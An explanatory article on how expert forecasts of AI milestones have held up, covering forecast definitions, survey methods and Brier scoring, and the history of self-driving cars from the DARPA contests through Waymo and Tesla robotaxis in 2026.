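# How Expert Forecasts of AI Milestones Have Fared: Self-Driving Cars, Warehouse Robots, Weeding Robots and General AI

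## How a forecast of an AI milestone is judged

An AI milestone is an achievement by a computer system or robot, defined specifically enough that people can later tell whether it has happened. Examples include driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel and folding a shirt as fast as a shop assistant. Researchers, economists and company executives have predicted dates for such achievements since the 1950s. Many of those dates have now passed, so careful checking can show who was right.

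Forecasts about self-driving cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described driving through traffic as a task beyond computers. In 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that within five years "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of ..." (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). Lyft was then testing self-driving cars with General Motors in San Francisco and Phoenix (Krisher 2016, *Exec: Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars in 5 years*). In 2021 human drivers still carried nearly all of Lyft's passengers.

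By September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running robotaxis (ride-hailing cars with no human driver on board) in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). So Levy and Murnane were wrong about what computers could do, and Zimmer was wrong about how soon computers would do most of the driving at his company. These forecasts were about different events, and much of the difficulty in judging forecasts comes from confusing such events.

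### Demonstration, feasibility, service, wide use

A demonstration is a machine doing the task at least once, often on a route or in a room that its makers picked. Feasibility is a looser idea, but it has a fixed meaning in the surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counts a task as feasible if at least one of the richest labs could build a system for it in less than a year after deciding to, whether or not any lab would decide to. A first commercial service begins when customers somewhere can regularly pay for the service. Wide use is measured by the share of driving, picking or weeding that machines do.

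The time between these events varies greatly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between a capability existing, its deployment, and its effects on society. They point out that American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

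Whether a forecast was right can depend on how the milestone is defined, as Waymo's launch in Dallas shows. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company opened there in February 2026 to people on an interest list, and carried nearly 150,000 of them before letting anyone hail a car on 4 August. It had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. Suppose a forecast had said that driverless taxis would reach Dallas by 1 July 2026. If that means a first service, the forecast was right, and the milestone came months early. If it means a taxi that any visitor can hail, the forecast was wrong by about five weeks. If the taxi must also use freeways, as a human driver would, the forecast was wrong and the milestone had still not been reached in August. A forecast that most taxi rides in Dallas would be driverless would have to be judged by market share rather than by a launch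 date.

Claims about cars also need to specify a level of automation, because "self-driving" covers anything from lane-keeping to an empty driver's seat. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, published by the US road-safety regulator, explains in plain words the 0-to-5 scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible throughout. At Level 3 the car drives, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within limited service areas. At Level 5 it needs no human driver on any road, in any conditions.

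The CCAM taxonomy's *Level 4* (2025) entry takes its formal definition from the SAE standard. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task and also the fallback, meaning whatever the car must do when something fails, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". It only has to do this within a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The definition sets no minimum size for that domain, so a shuttle circling one business park can be Level 4, and so can a fleet in 14 cities. This made "Level 4 by 2020" a much weaker promise than it sounded.

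### Medians and resolution criteria

Most group forecasts are given as medians, or middle answers. The median is usually the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but it can easily be misread as the year in which the group expects the event. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could beat people at every task. The median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years. Arrival after 20 years would have somewhat surprised the middle respondent but would not have contradicted the forecast.

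These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked other respondents for the probability of the same event within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, where the first group's answers implied 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect seven years later in a survey of 2,778 researchers. People who named a year put even odds 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put them 34 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so the survey team gives both equal weight. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year at which the average crosses 50%. The headline dates from these surveys are therefore points on an averaged curve, though reports often call them medians.

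A resolution criterion is the rule for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Some of the robot tasks in the 2016 survey had good criteria. The laundry task required a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, so a video of a robot slowly folding one towel would not count. The running task required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. The Lego task required a robot to assemble any set from the pieces and instructions, using hardware not specialised for the job.

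The word "feasible" makes it easier to show that a forecast on the laundry question was too pessimistic than too optimistic, though. If a robot does the task before the forecast date, the forecast was too late. If the date passes and no robot has done it, a defender can always argue that some rich lab could have managed it within a year but chose to work on other things.

Other criteria cause trouble because readers lose track of them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panelists had instead forecast the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. An expert could think rapid progress quite unlikely and still expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.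 The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

A benchmark can also change after a forecast is made. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. Because the test's problems keep changing, scores on a later set could be lower. The experts look far too cautious, but a strict verdict depends on which set is used to judge the forecast.

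### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for events with a clear criterion. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

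Squaring the error encourages forecasters to state the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For events that happen four times in five, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average. A forecast of 100% averages 0.20, because it scores 1 the one time in five that the event doesn't happen. Zimmer gave no probability, but if "will" means 100%, his forecast scores 1, the worst possible score.

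Scores are comparable only on the same questions. If one event in ten on a list comes true, a forecaster can score 0.09 without any insight by giving every event a 10% chance. A score on a single long-range question also shows almost nothing about who understands AI better. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years. That did not happen, so the forecast scores 0.01. A sceptic who had said 1% would score 0.0001, and both are good scores.

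### What "general AI" means in a forecast

The event in that last example is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The bar is very high, since a system that outclasses every mathematician but cannot rewire a house would not meet it.

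An older definition under the same name set a lower bar. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", with no condition on cost. Other things being equal, people should expect machines to meet this lower bar sooner, so a later date in a newer survey doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become more pessimistic.

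Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, it should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. But in 2016 the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Respondents asked about full automation first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation". Others may have assumed that employers must actually adopt the machines, although the question says otherwise. Sarma and colleagues make that mistake when they describe the 2116 date as requiring deployment. Neither date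 deserves much trust to within a decade, because the same pool of experts put events that should nearly coincide 69 years apart.

Sarma and colleagues trace the term "transformative AI" to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who meant AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often use a measurable threshold instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI could be transformative without mastering every task, if it mastered enough of the important ones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could also exist in a laboratory for a while before it had any effect on society.

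### The early record on general AI

Muehlhauser (2016), a review of the original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that some early AI researchers, but by no means all, thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. This partly supports the common account that the field's founders, from their 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College on, wrongly promised such machines within twenty years. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a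 man can do, but he did so in a passage arguing that people would keep the advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years off. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who was also at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

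The only early survey Muehlhauser found shows a divided field. Of 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. By 2022 the first two groups were wrong, at least on any demanding reading of "adult human", and only the largest group could still be right. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and Muehlhauser knew of no further survey until 2005. The best-known collection of individual forecasts contains 65, about 70% of which come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. This is weak evidence for any general rule about how experts err on general AI, including the popular claim that they always say it is twenty years away.

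## Driving before 2010: a task computers were said to be unable to do

The best-known claim that computers could not drive came from a study of why American industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the labour economists Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed that computers take over work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, and make people more productive at solving new problems and persuading others. To test this on employment data from 1960 to 1998, they had to sort tasks by whether they suited computers, and they classed driving as a task that did not.

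"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) defined a task as "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving a car through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque were not routine, because nobody could "at present" describe the necessary seeing and moving as a set of rules. The paper's table of predictions lists truck driving and janitorial work as jobs where computers had little chance to replace workers or help them.

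Levy and Murnane made this case to general readers in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). In a famous passage from the second chapter, "Why People Still Matter", they describe a truck driver taking in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. A programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors to capture the same information, they wrote, but a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that "it is hard ..." behind what the driver does. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT quote the passage, with cuts, in an excerpt from their own book that accompanies WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012).

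They gave no date in this passage and worded their claims cautiously. They wrote that putting such knowledge into software was enormously difficult "at present" and that computers could not "easily" replace truck drivers. In the opening chapter, they wrote that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Later writers left out these qualifications. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reported that the book declared driving in traffic "not automatable", and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that it declared driving "insusceptible to automation".

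Nobody can give the claim a Brier score, because it came without a date or a probability. It was correct as a description of 2004. But Levy and Murnane also asked what well-paid work would be left for people "both now and in the future", and they advised schools on what to teach. Readers could reasonably take the book as a guide to the next few decades, and over that period its driving example turned out to be wrong.

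The two economists had reason to be wary of bold predictions. Their book opens with a committee that warned President Johnson in 1964 that computers would cause mass unemployment. Forty years later, no one had built a computer that could cross a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl, as a four-year-old can. Computers could already play decent chess in 1964, which made it easy to assume they would soon manage such tasks.

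### Polanyi's paradox and the gap in the argument

Written out in steps, the argument about driving runs like this:

1. A computer carries out a task by following rules.
2. A programmer must supply the rules, so somebody must be able to state them.
3. Nobody can state the rules a driver uses to turn left across traffic.
4. So nobody can program a computer to make the turn, and driving stays with people.

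The claim that drivers cannot state their rules rests on the work of the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He used driving as an example, arguing that schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor (2014) named the problem after him in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A driver waiting to turn can see whether a gap in the traffic is long enough, or that an approaching driver is slowing to let her through. If asked for her rule, she will probably say that she goes when it is safe, but a programmer would still need a rule for judging what is safe.

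Computer scientists often call the same phenomenon Moravec's paradox. Seeing and handling objects, which people find easy, is often hard for machines, while reasoning that people find hard can be easy for them. Autor prefers the name Polanyi's paradox because Polanyi's idea also explains the pattern. People invented arithmetic and logic as formal systems with explicit rules, but sight and balance evolved, so engineers have to work out the rules for them.

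Polanyi was right about drivers, but it doesn't follow that a person must supply the rules. Suppose engineers record thousands of left turns. For every gap in the traffic they note its length in seconds, *g*, whether the road was wet (*w* = 1) or dry (*w* = 0), and whether the driver went. They then fit a formula for the probability that a driver goes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bg* + *cw*))

Software searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best match the record. If it finds −12, 2 and −2, drivers have an even chance of accepting a six-second gap on a dry road and a seven-second gap on a wet one. The computer now has a rule to follow that no driver stated and no programmer knew beforehand. A real system would need far more than three numbers, but it would work on the same principle.

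A self-driving car does not have to use the same rule as a human driver. A car with radar can measure that an oncoming vehicle is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, so the vehicle will arrive in four seconds. If the turn takes five seconds, the car waits. An engineer can write that rule without knowing how people judge gaps. Levy and Murnane looked for rules that "replicate a driver's behavior", but the car only has to get across safely. Much of the difficulty then lies in recognising what is on the road, which is where learning from examples helps most.

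Autor and colleagues had noted several of these workarounds in footnotes. They observed that a machine does not need to be flexible if people control its surroundings well enough. They also warned against assuming that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. Cash machines, for example, replaced much of a bank teller's work without making polite conversation. They mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, but said these had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

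That was a fair summary of the previous decades, but there was already evidence that computers could learn such tasks. By 1998 a system using neural networks was reading several million bank cheques a day, which weakens the handwriting example. In the late 1980s a network at Carnegie Mellon University had learned to steer a van by watching a person drive. In 1995 another Carnegie Mellon vehicle, using different software, steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego while people worked the pedals. This work showed that driving skill did not have to come from a programmer's explicit description, although motorway steering is far easier than city traffic and the results did not show that computers would soon manage a left turn.

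### The DARPA contests

The US military's research agency, DARPA, began a series of races for driverless vehicles the same year Levy and Murnane's book came out. The vehicles had to drive with nobody on board or steering remotely.

| Contest | Course | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | About 150 miles of the Mojave Desert | No ordinary traffic | Nobody finished; the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles |
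| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of the Mojave Desert | No ordinary traffic; teams received the route as a list of satellite coordinates two hours before the start | 5 of 23 finished; Stanford University's Stanley won in just under 7 hours |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air force base in California | Traffic rules, other robots and cars with human drivers; no pedestrians or traffic lights | 6 of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in a little over 4 hours |

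The 2004 result supported Levy and Murnane at the time, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee write, but it was a poor guide to the near future. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a course of similar length, each going more than sixteen times as far as the best vehicle of 2004.

Stanley won partly because it could learn what drivable ground looked like. Its laser scanners measured the shape of the ground accurately, but only for about 20 metres ahead, too short a distance to stop safely at high speed. A camera covered a much longer distance, but desert tracks vary in colour and change with the light, so no fixed description of "road" would work all day. The software therefore recorded the colours of nearby ground that the lasers had found to be flat, and marked more distant ground with similar colours as probably drivable. It updated these colours continuously as the track went from grey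 gravel to brown dirt. When the camera images showed clear road far ahead, Stanley could speed up.

The Stanford team also used human driving as data. A person drove the car over ground it could safely cross, and the software adjusted its obstacle detection to treat that ground as passable, without the driver having to explain why she chose one path over another.

But Stanley won in empty desert, so its win did not refute what the economists had written about driving in cities. The 2007 contest came much closer. In one qualifying test, the robots had to turn left repeatedly across oncoming traffic driven by people. Levy and Murnane had chosen this manoeuvre three years earlier as their example of the difficulty. The software that handled junctions relied heavily on rules written by engineers, like the radar calculation above. So programmers could write workable rules for a left turn, at least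 at low speed on a closed course with no pedestrians.

### Google's cars in 2010

Leading figures from the winning teams then went to Google. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started the company's car project. Chris Urmson, who had played key roles on the Carnegie Mellon teams, joined him there (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2010).

Google revealed the project on 9 October 2010. Its cars had covered more than 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional human control, and 1,000 miles with no human intervention, according to VentureBeat. The routes included the hairpin bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco, the Golden Gate Bridge and the coast road. The institute counted eight cars, while VentureBeat counted seven. In the only accident, another driver hit a Google car from behind at a traffic light.

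The news surprised people who followed the company for a living. Two weeks earlier its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had told a conference that cars ought to drive themselves. Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010) recounts how its writer and a colleague laughed about it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admitted in a later book that only a few years before they rode in one of the cars in 2012, they had been "sure that computers would not be able to drive cars". Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read* reprints the line from a review in *The Economist*.

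A trained person always sat in the driving seat of Google's cars, ready to take over, and people had driven the roads beforehand to collect map data, as The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) described. The cars drove less than 1% as far without intervention as they did with occasional help. The mileage alone is not enough to determine how often the supervisors stepped in, or what would have happened if they had not. The project was still only a demonstration, though an impressive one, and unlike the DARPA contests it took place in real traffic.

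Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless called the cars "fully autonomous" and wrote that the challenge of driving on populated roads "has largely been met". They were right that Levy and Murnane's example no longer marked a firm limit, but they treated the problem as nearly finished far too early. Thrun was more careful. He put deployment more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

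Levy and Murnane kept their general argument after Google's announcement. In *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs* (2013), they still contrasted a robot arm moving between fixed points with a person fetching an apple across a crowded room. They added carrying furniture into an apartment as an example and no longer included driving.

### Autor and Susskind on what machines can learn

By 2014 Autor accepted that computers had begun to drive, which people had thought impossible for them a few years before. But he argued that journalists and experts were exaggerating how far machines could replace workers. The obstacles to automating work that needs flexibility, judgement and common sense "remain immense", he wrote. For tasks whose rules nobody knew, engineers could either simplify the machine's surroundings until it needed little flexibility or let it learn from examples.

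Autor thought Google's car relied mainly on simplified surroundings. The car matched its sensor data against maps that people had painstakingly prepared, showing the exact position of roads, signals and signs. It could brake or steer around a pedestrian, but if it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic, it signalled for its human operator to take over. He compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks". On this view, Google had got round Polanyi's paradox largely by mapping the streets in advance.

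Autor was undecided about machine learning, and used the problem of recognising a chair to explain why. If a programmer defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools, but a looser definition will let in tables. A learning program avoids the need for a definition by studying thousands of labelled pictures. Autor doubted this would be enough, because chairs are made for sitting on, and a program that has learned only what they look like might accept a traffic cone. He reported that some computer scientists expected more data and computing power to bring machines to human level or beyond, while others thought machines would be right on average but miss the exceptions that matter most.

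Autor's account of the Google car fit the evidence available in 2014, and the worry about exceptions was especially apt for driving, where a rare mistake can kill someone. He was less persuasive on how fast machine learning was improving. His examples included a Google network that used 16,000 processors to find cats in YouTube videos, and IBM's quiz-playing computer naming Toronto as an American city. He did call his examples prototypes and said the technology was improving quickly. But a neural network had already won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. By 2014 there was reason to expect rapid progress in machine vision, even though driving without supervision remained unproven. Like the 2003 article, Autor's paper described current obstacles without predicting when they would be overcome.

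The economist Daniel Susskind thought the trouble went deeper than a few bad examples. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argued that economists who divide jobs into tasks had repeatedly underestimated machines. Besides driving, he listed these cases:

- Autor and colleagues had classed legal writing and medical diagnosis as nonroutine in 2003. By 2018 most large law practices used software to draft documents, and a Stanford system trained on 129,450 images could identify skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists.
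- In 2013 Autor and a co-author wrote that taking orders and waiting at tables could not readily be automated. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay.
- In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as an example of a task beyond computers. An app that identified birds appeared the same year.

The pattern is real, but several of the cases are weaker than they look. Tablets take orders and payments but cannot serve food. The bird app works from still photographs. Software that fills in legal documents can follow explicit rules, which fits the economists' theory. For driving, Susskind wrote that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 article. He presumably meant the cars in the 2005 desert race, but the article had specified city traffic. In a footnote he concedes that the early cars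 had a low level of autonomy, and thanks Frank Levy for the point.

Susskind's explanation of the errors is stronger than his list. Autor had written that learning machines infer the rules people unknowingly follow. Susskind replied that many machines find rules of their own. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it made a move that generations of players had considered terrible. Its successor learned by playing against itself for three days, without any human games to copy. So whether people can explain how they do something is a poor test of whether a machine can do it. Stanley's software had already used both methods, learning which bumps were harmless from a human driver and what colour the road was from its own lasers.

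Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can write a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not people do it that way. This corrects the mistake in the argument about the left turn, but it is much less useful for forecasting, because people usually find out whether a task is routinisable by trying to build the machine. An economist using the idea in 2004 would have had no reason to rule out driverless taxis, but could not have told whether they would take five years or fifty.

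## Driving from 2012 to 2026: promised dates and actual robotaxis

The economists had avoided naming a year for driverless cars, but between 2013 and 2019 the heads of Nissan, Ford, Lyft and Tesla all promised them by dates that have now passed. The table lists these promises alongside forecasts from two people known as sceptics: Chris Urmson, who led Google's car project before co-founding the start-up Aurora, and Todd Litman, a transport researcher in Canada. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) gives the dates in the last row.

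| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan-Renault, August 2013 | Several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Missed, if the phrase meant cars that need no driver |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
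| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car for ride-hailing, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that need no human attention | 2020 | Missed |
| Urmson, Aurora, April 2019 | Small deployments within five years, then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years | 2024, then about 2049 to 2069 | First part right, second part open |
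| Litman, April 2026 | Half of new vehicles autonomous in 2045 at the earliest, half of all vehicles in 2060 | 2045 and 2060 | Open |

### What the forecasters actually promised

Ghosn's promise shrank within a year. In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would have several self-driving models ready by 2020 and wanted the feature across its range within two generations of car. It promised old and disabled people "true independence and mobility", which only makes sense if the car needs no capable driver. In July 2014 Ghosn gave a more modest timetable. Nissan's *Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for autonomous drive technologies* (2014) put lane control and highway traffic features first, over four years, with "Autonomous Drive" still due by 2020. The next day The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?* reported that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous. By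 2020 Nissan was selling a Level 2 system that could steer on Japanese motorways while the driver watched the road.

Ford's promise is much easier to judge, because the company named an automation level, a use and a year. In a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford said it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that private buyers would have to wait until later. Level 4 cars may be limited to a certain area, so Fields never promised a car that could go anywhere. Ford still missed its target, and in 2022 it and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system.

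From 2015 to 2019, Musk kept predicting that major advances in self-driving were one or two years away. Victor Luckerson of The Ringer collected his statements in a 2019 article, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes at length in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. In 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy by 2017, and in 2016 he expected the coast-to-coast drive by the same year. In 2017 he thought owners would be able to sleep safely in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted that by the next year a million cars would drive so reliably that "no one needs to pay attention".

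Urmson's full forecast was more accurate than the part most often quoted. Luckerson reported him as saying that driverless cars would join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks took this to mean that cars able to drive anywhere were decades off. One of Brooks's readers replied with a fuller version from an interview in The Verge, where Urmson also predicted "small-scale deployments in the next five years" before the long phase-in. Brooks answered that the early services would run only in limited areas, and he was right. Someone who had heard only "30 to 50 years" would have been very surprised by the robotaxis of the 2020s.

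Urmson was too optimistic about fleet size, though. He told an SAE publication in 2019 that tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles would be on the road within five years. More than seven years later, Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 3,800.

### From one passenger to half a million rides a week

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a demonstration of a Google prototype with no steering wheel. The next year Google turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, which opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix to the general public in October 2020. Sebastian Thrun had correctly predicted in 2010 that deployment was more than eight years away.

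According to Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Brooks writes that the company had not been entirely open about its safety problems, including this crash. General Motors halted the service everywhere in late 2023 and closed it permanently in December 2024.

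Waymo kept growing, and by September 2026 it had at least 3,800 cars, based on Bloomberg's city figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, while Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each. The service area was about 350 square miles in Phoenix but only about 50 each in Dallas and Houston. In October, Waymo let anyone with its app hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

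By mid-November the count was 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The usual count in September was 14, but the increase may not reflect another launch. Herger points out that San José, which Waymo serves as part of the San Francisco area, can be counted separately.

Waymo publishes no exact national total of trips. In November it reported more than half a million a week on ordinary streets, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). California's 357,000 a week in September would be roughly two thirds of that. The mileage gives a similar share. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and Hubbard counts 33.3 million in California between July and September.

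Herger's guess of 4 million trips a month nationally, or more than 900,000 a week, is far too high. He scaled up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area, but the state regulator counted only about 1.5 million in all of California, including Los Angeles, in the busiest month on record.

Growth was less steady than the September record suggests. Hubbard shows that rides in California that month were 50% above the previous September, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above its April peak. Over the whole quarter, rides fell 3% while miles driven rose 18%, so a forecaster who tracked only mileage would have missed the decline in rides. Cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or that cars were getting into position for new areas.

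### Tesla, Zoox, China and trucks

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. By June 2026 the service covered the whole metropolitan area but had only about 20 cars without monitors, according to 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, in China's National Business Daily. Musk had planned on 500 by the end of 2025. Texas had 42 Tesla robotaxis registered that month, compared with 577 from Waymo.

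Tesla's mileage then rose quickly from a very low base. In July the company told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla's cars averaged about 14,000 miles a day over those six weeks. Waymo covers about 550,000 miles a day, so it drives Tesla's entire total every two days. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo's lead at 200 million miles.

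Amazon's Zoox was the only other American service that Brooks considered genuine in January 2026, and he called it a very distant second. The other large market is China. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of industry leaders, reports more than 250,000 commercial robotaxi rides a week there and more than 450,000 in the United States.

Driverless trucks are further behind. McKinsey describes their progress so far as first demonstrations. Urmson's company, Aurora, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty driver's seat in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. A loaded truck needs far longer to stop than a car and does much more damage in a crash. Trucking had looked like the easier problem because motorways have no pedestrians and few junctions.

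### Maps, sensors and remote assistance

A Waymo car drives only where the company has mapped the streets in detail, as did the Google car that David Autor compared in 2014 to a train on invisible tracks. The car's software can therefore work mainly on detecting whatever the map leaves out, such as other traffic.

The car carries three main kinds of sensor because each fails in different conditions. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, but they work poorly in darkness and glare. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure shapes and distances, and it works at night. Radar measures speed and works better in rain and fog. The software combines their data, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go over the next few seconds, and picks a path. Tesla relies on cameras and much less detailed maps. This makes each car cheaper, as 刘 notes, but leaves fewer independent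 checks when the cameras get something wrong.

If the software cannot determine what to do, the car can send a question to a person at one of Waymo's centres. The helper looks at the camera images and answers the question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a route. The software still steers the car and detects hazards, so a slow connection delays the trip but doesn't leave a moving car out of control.

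Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about four times per hundred rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of stops grew in proportion to total mileage, including miles driven without passengers.

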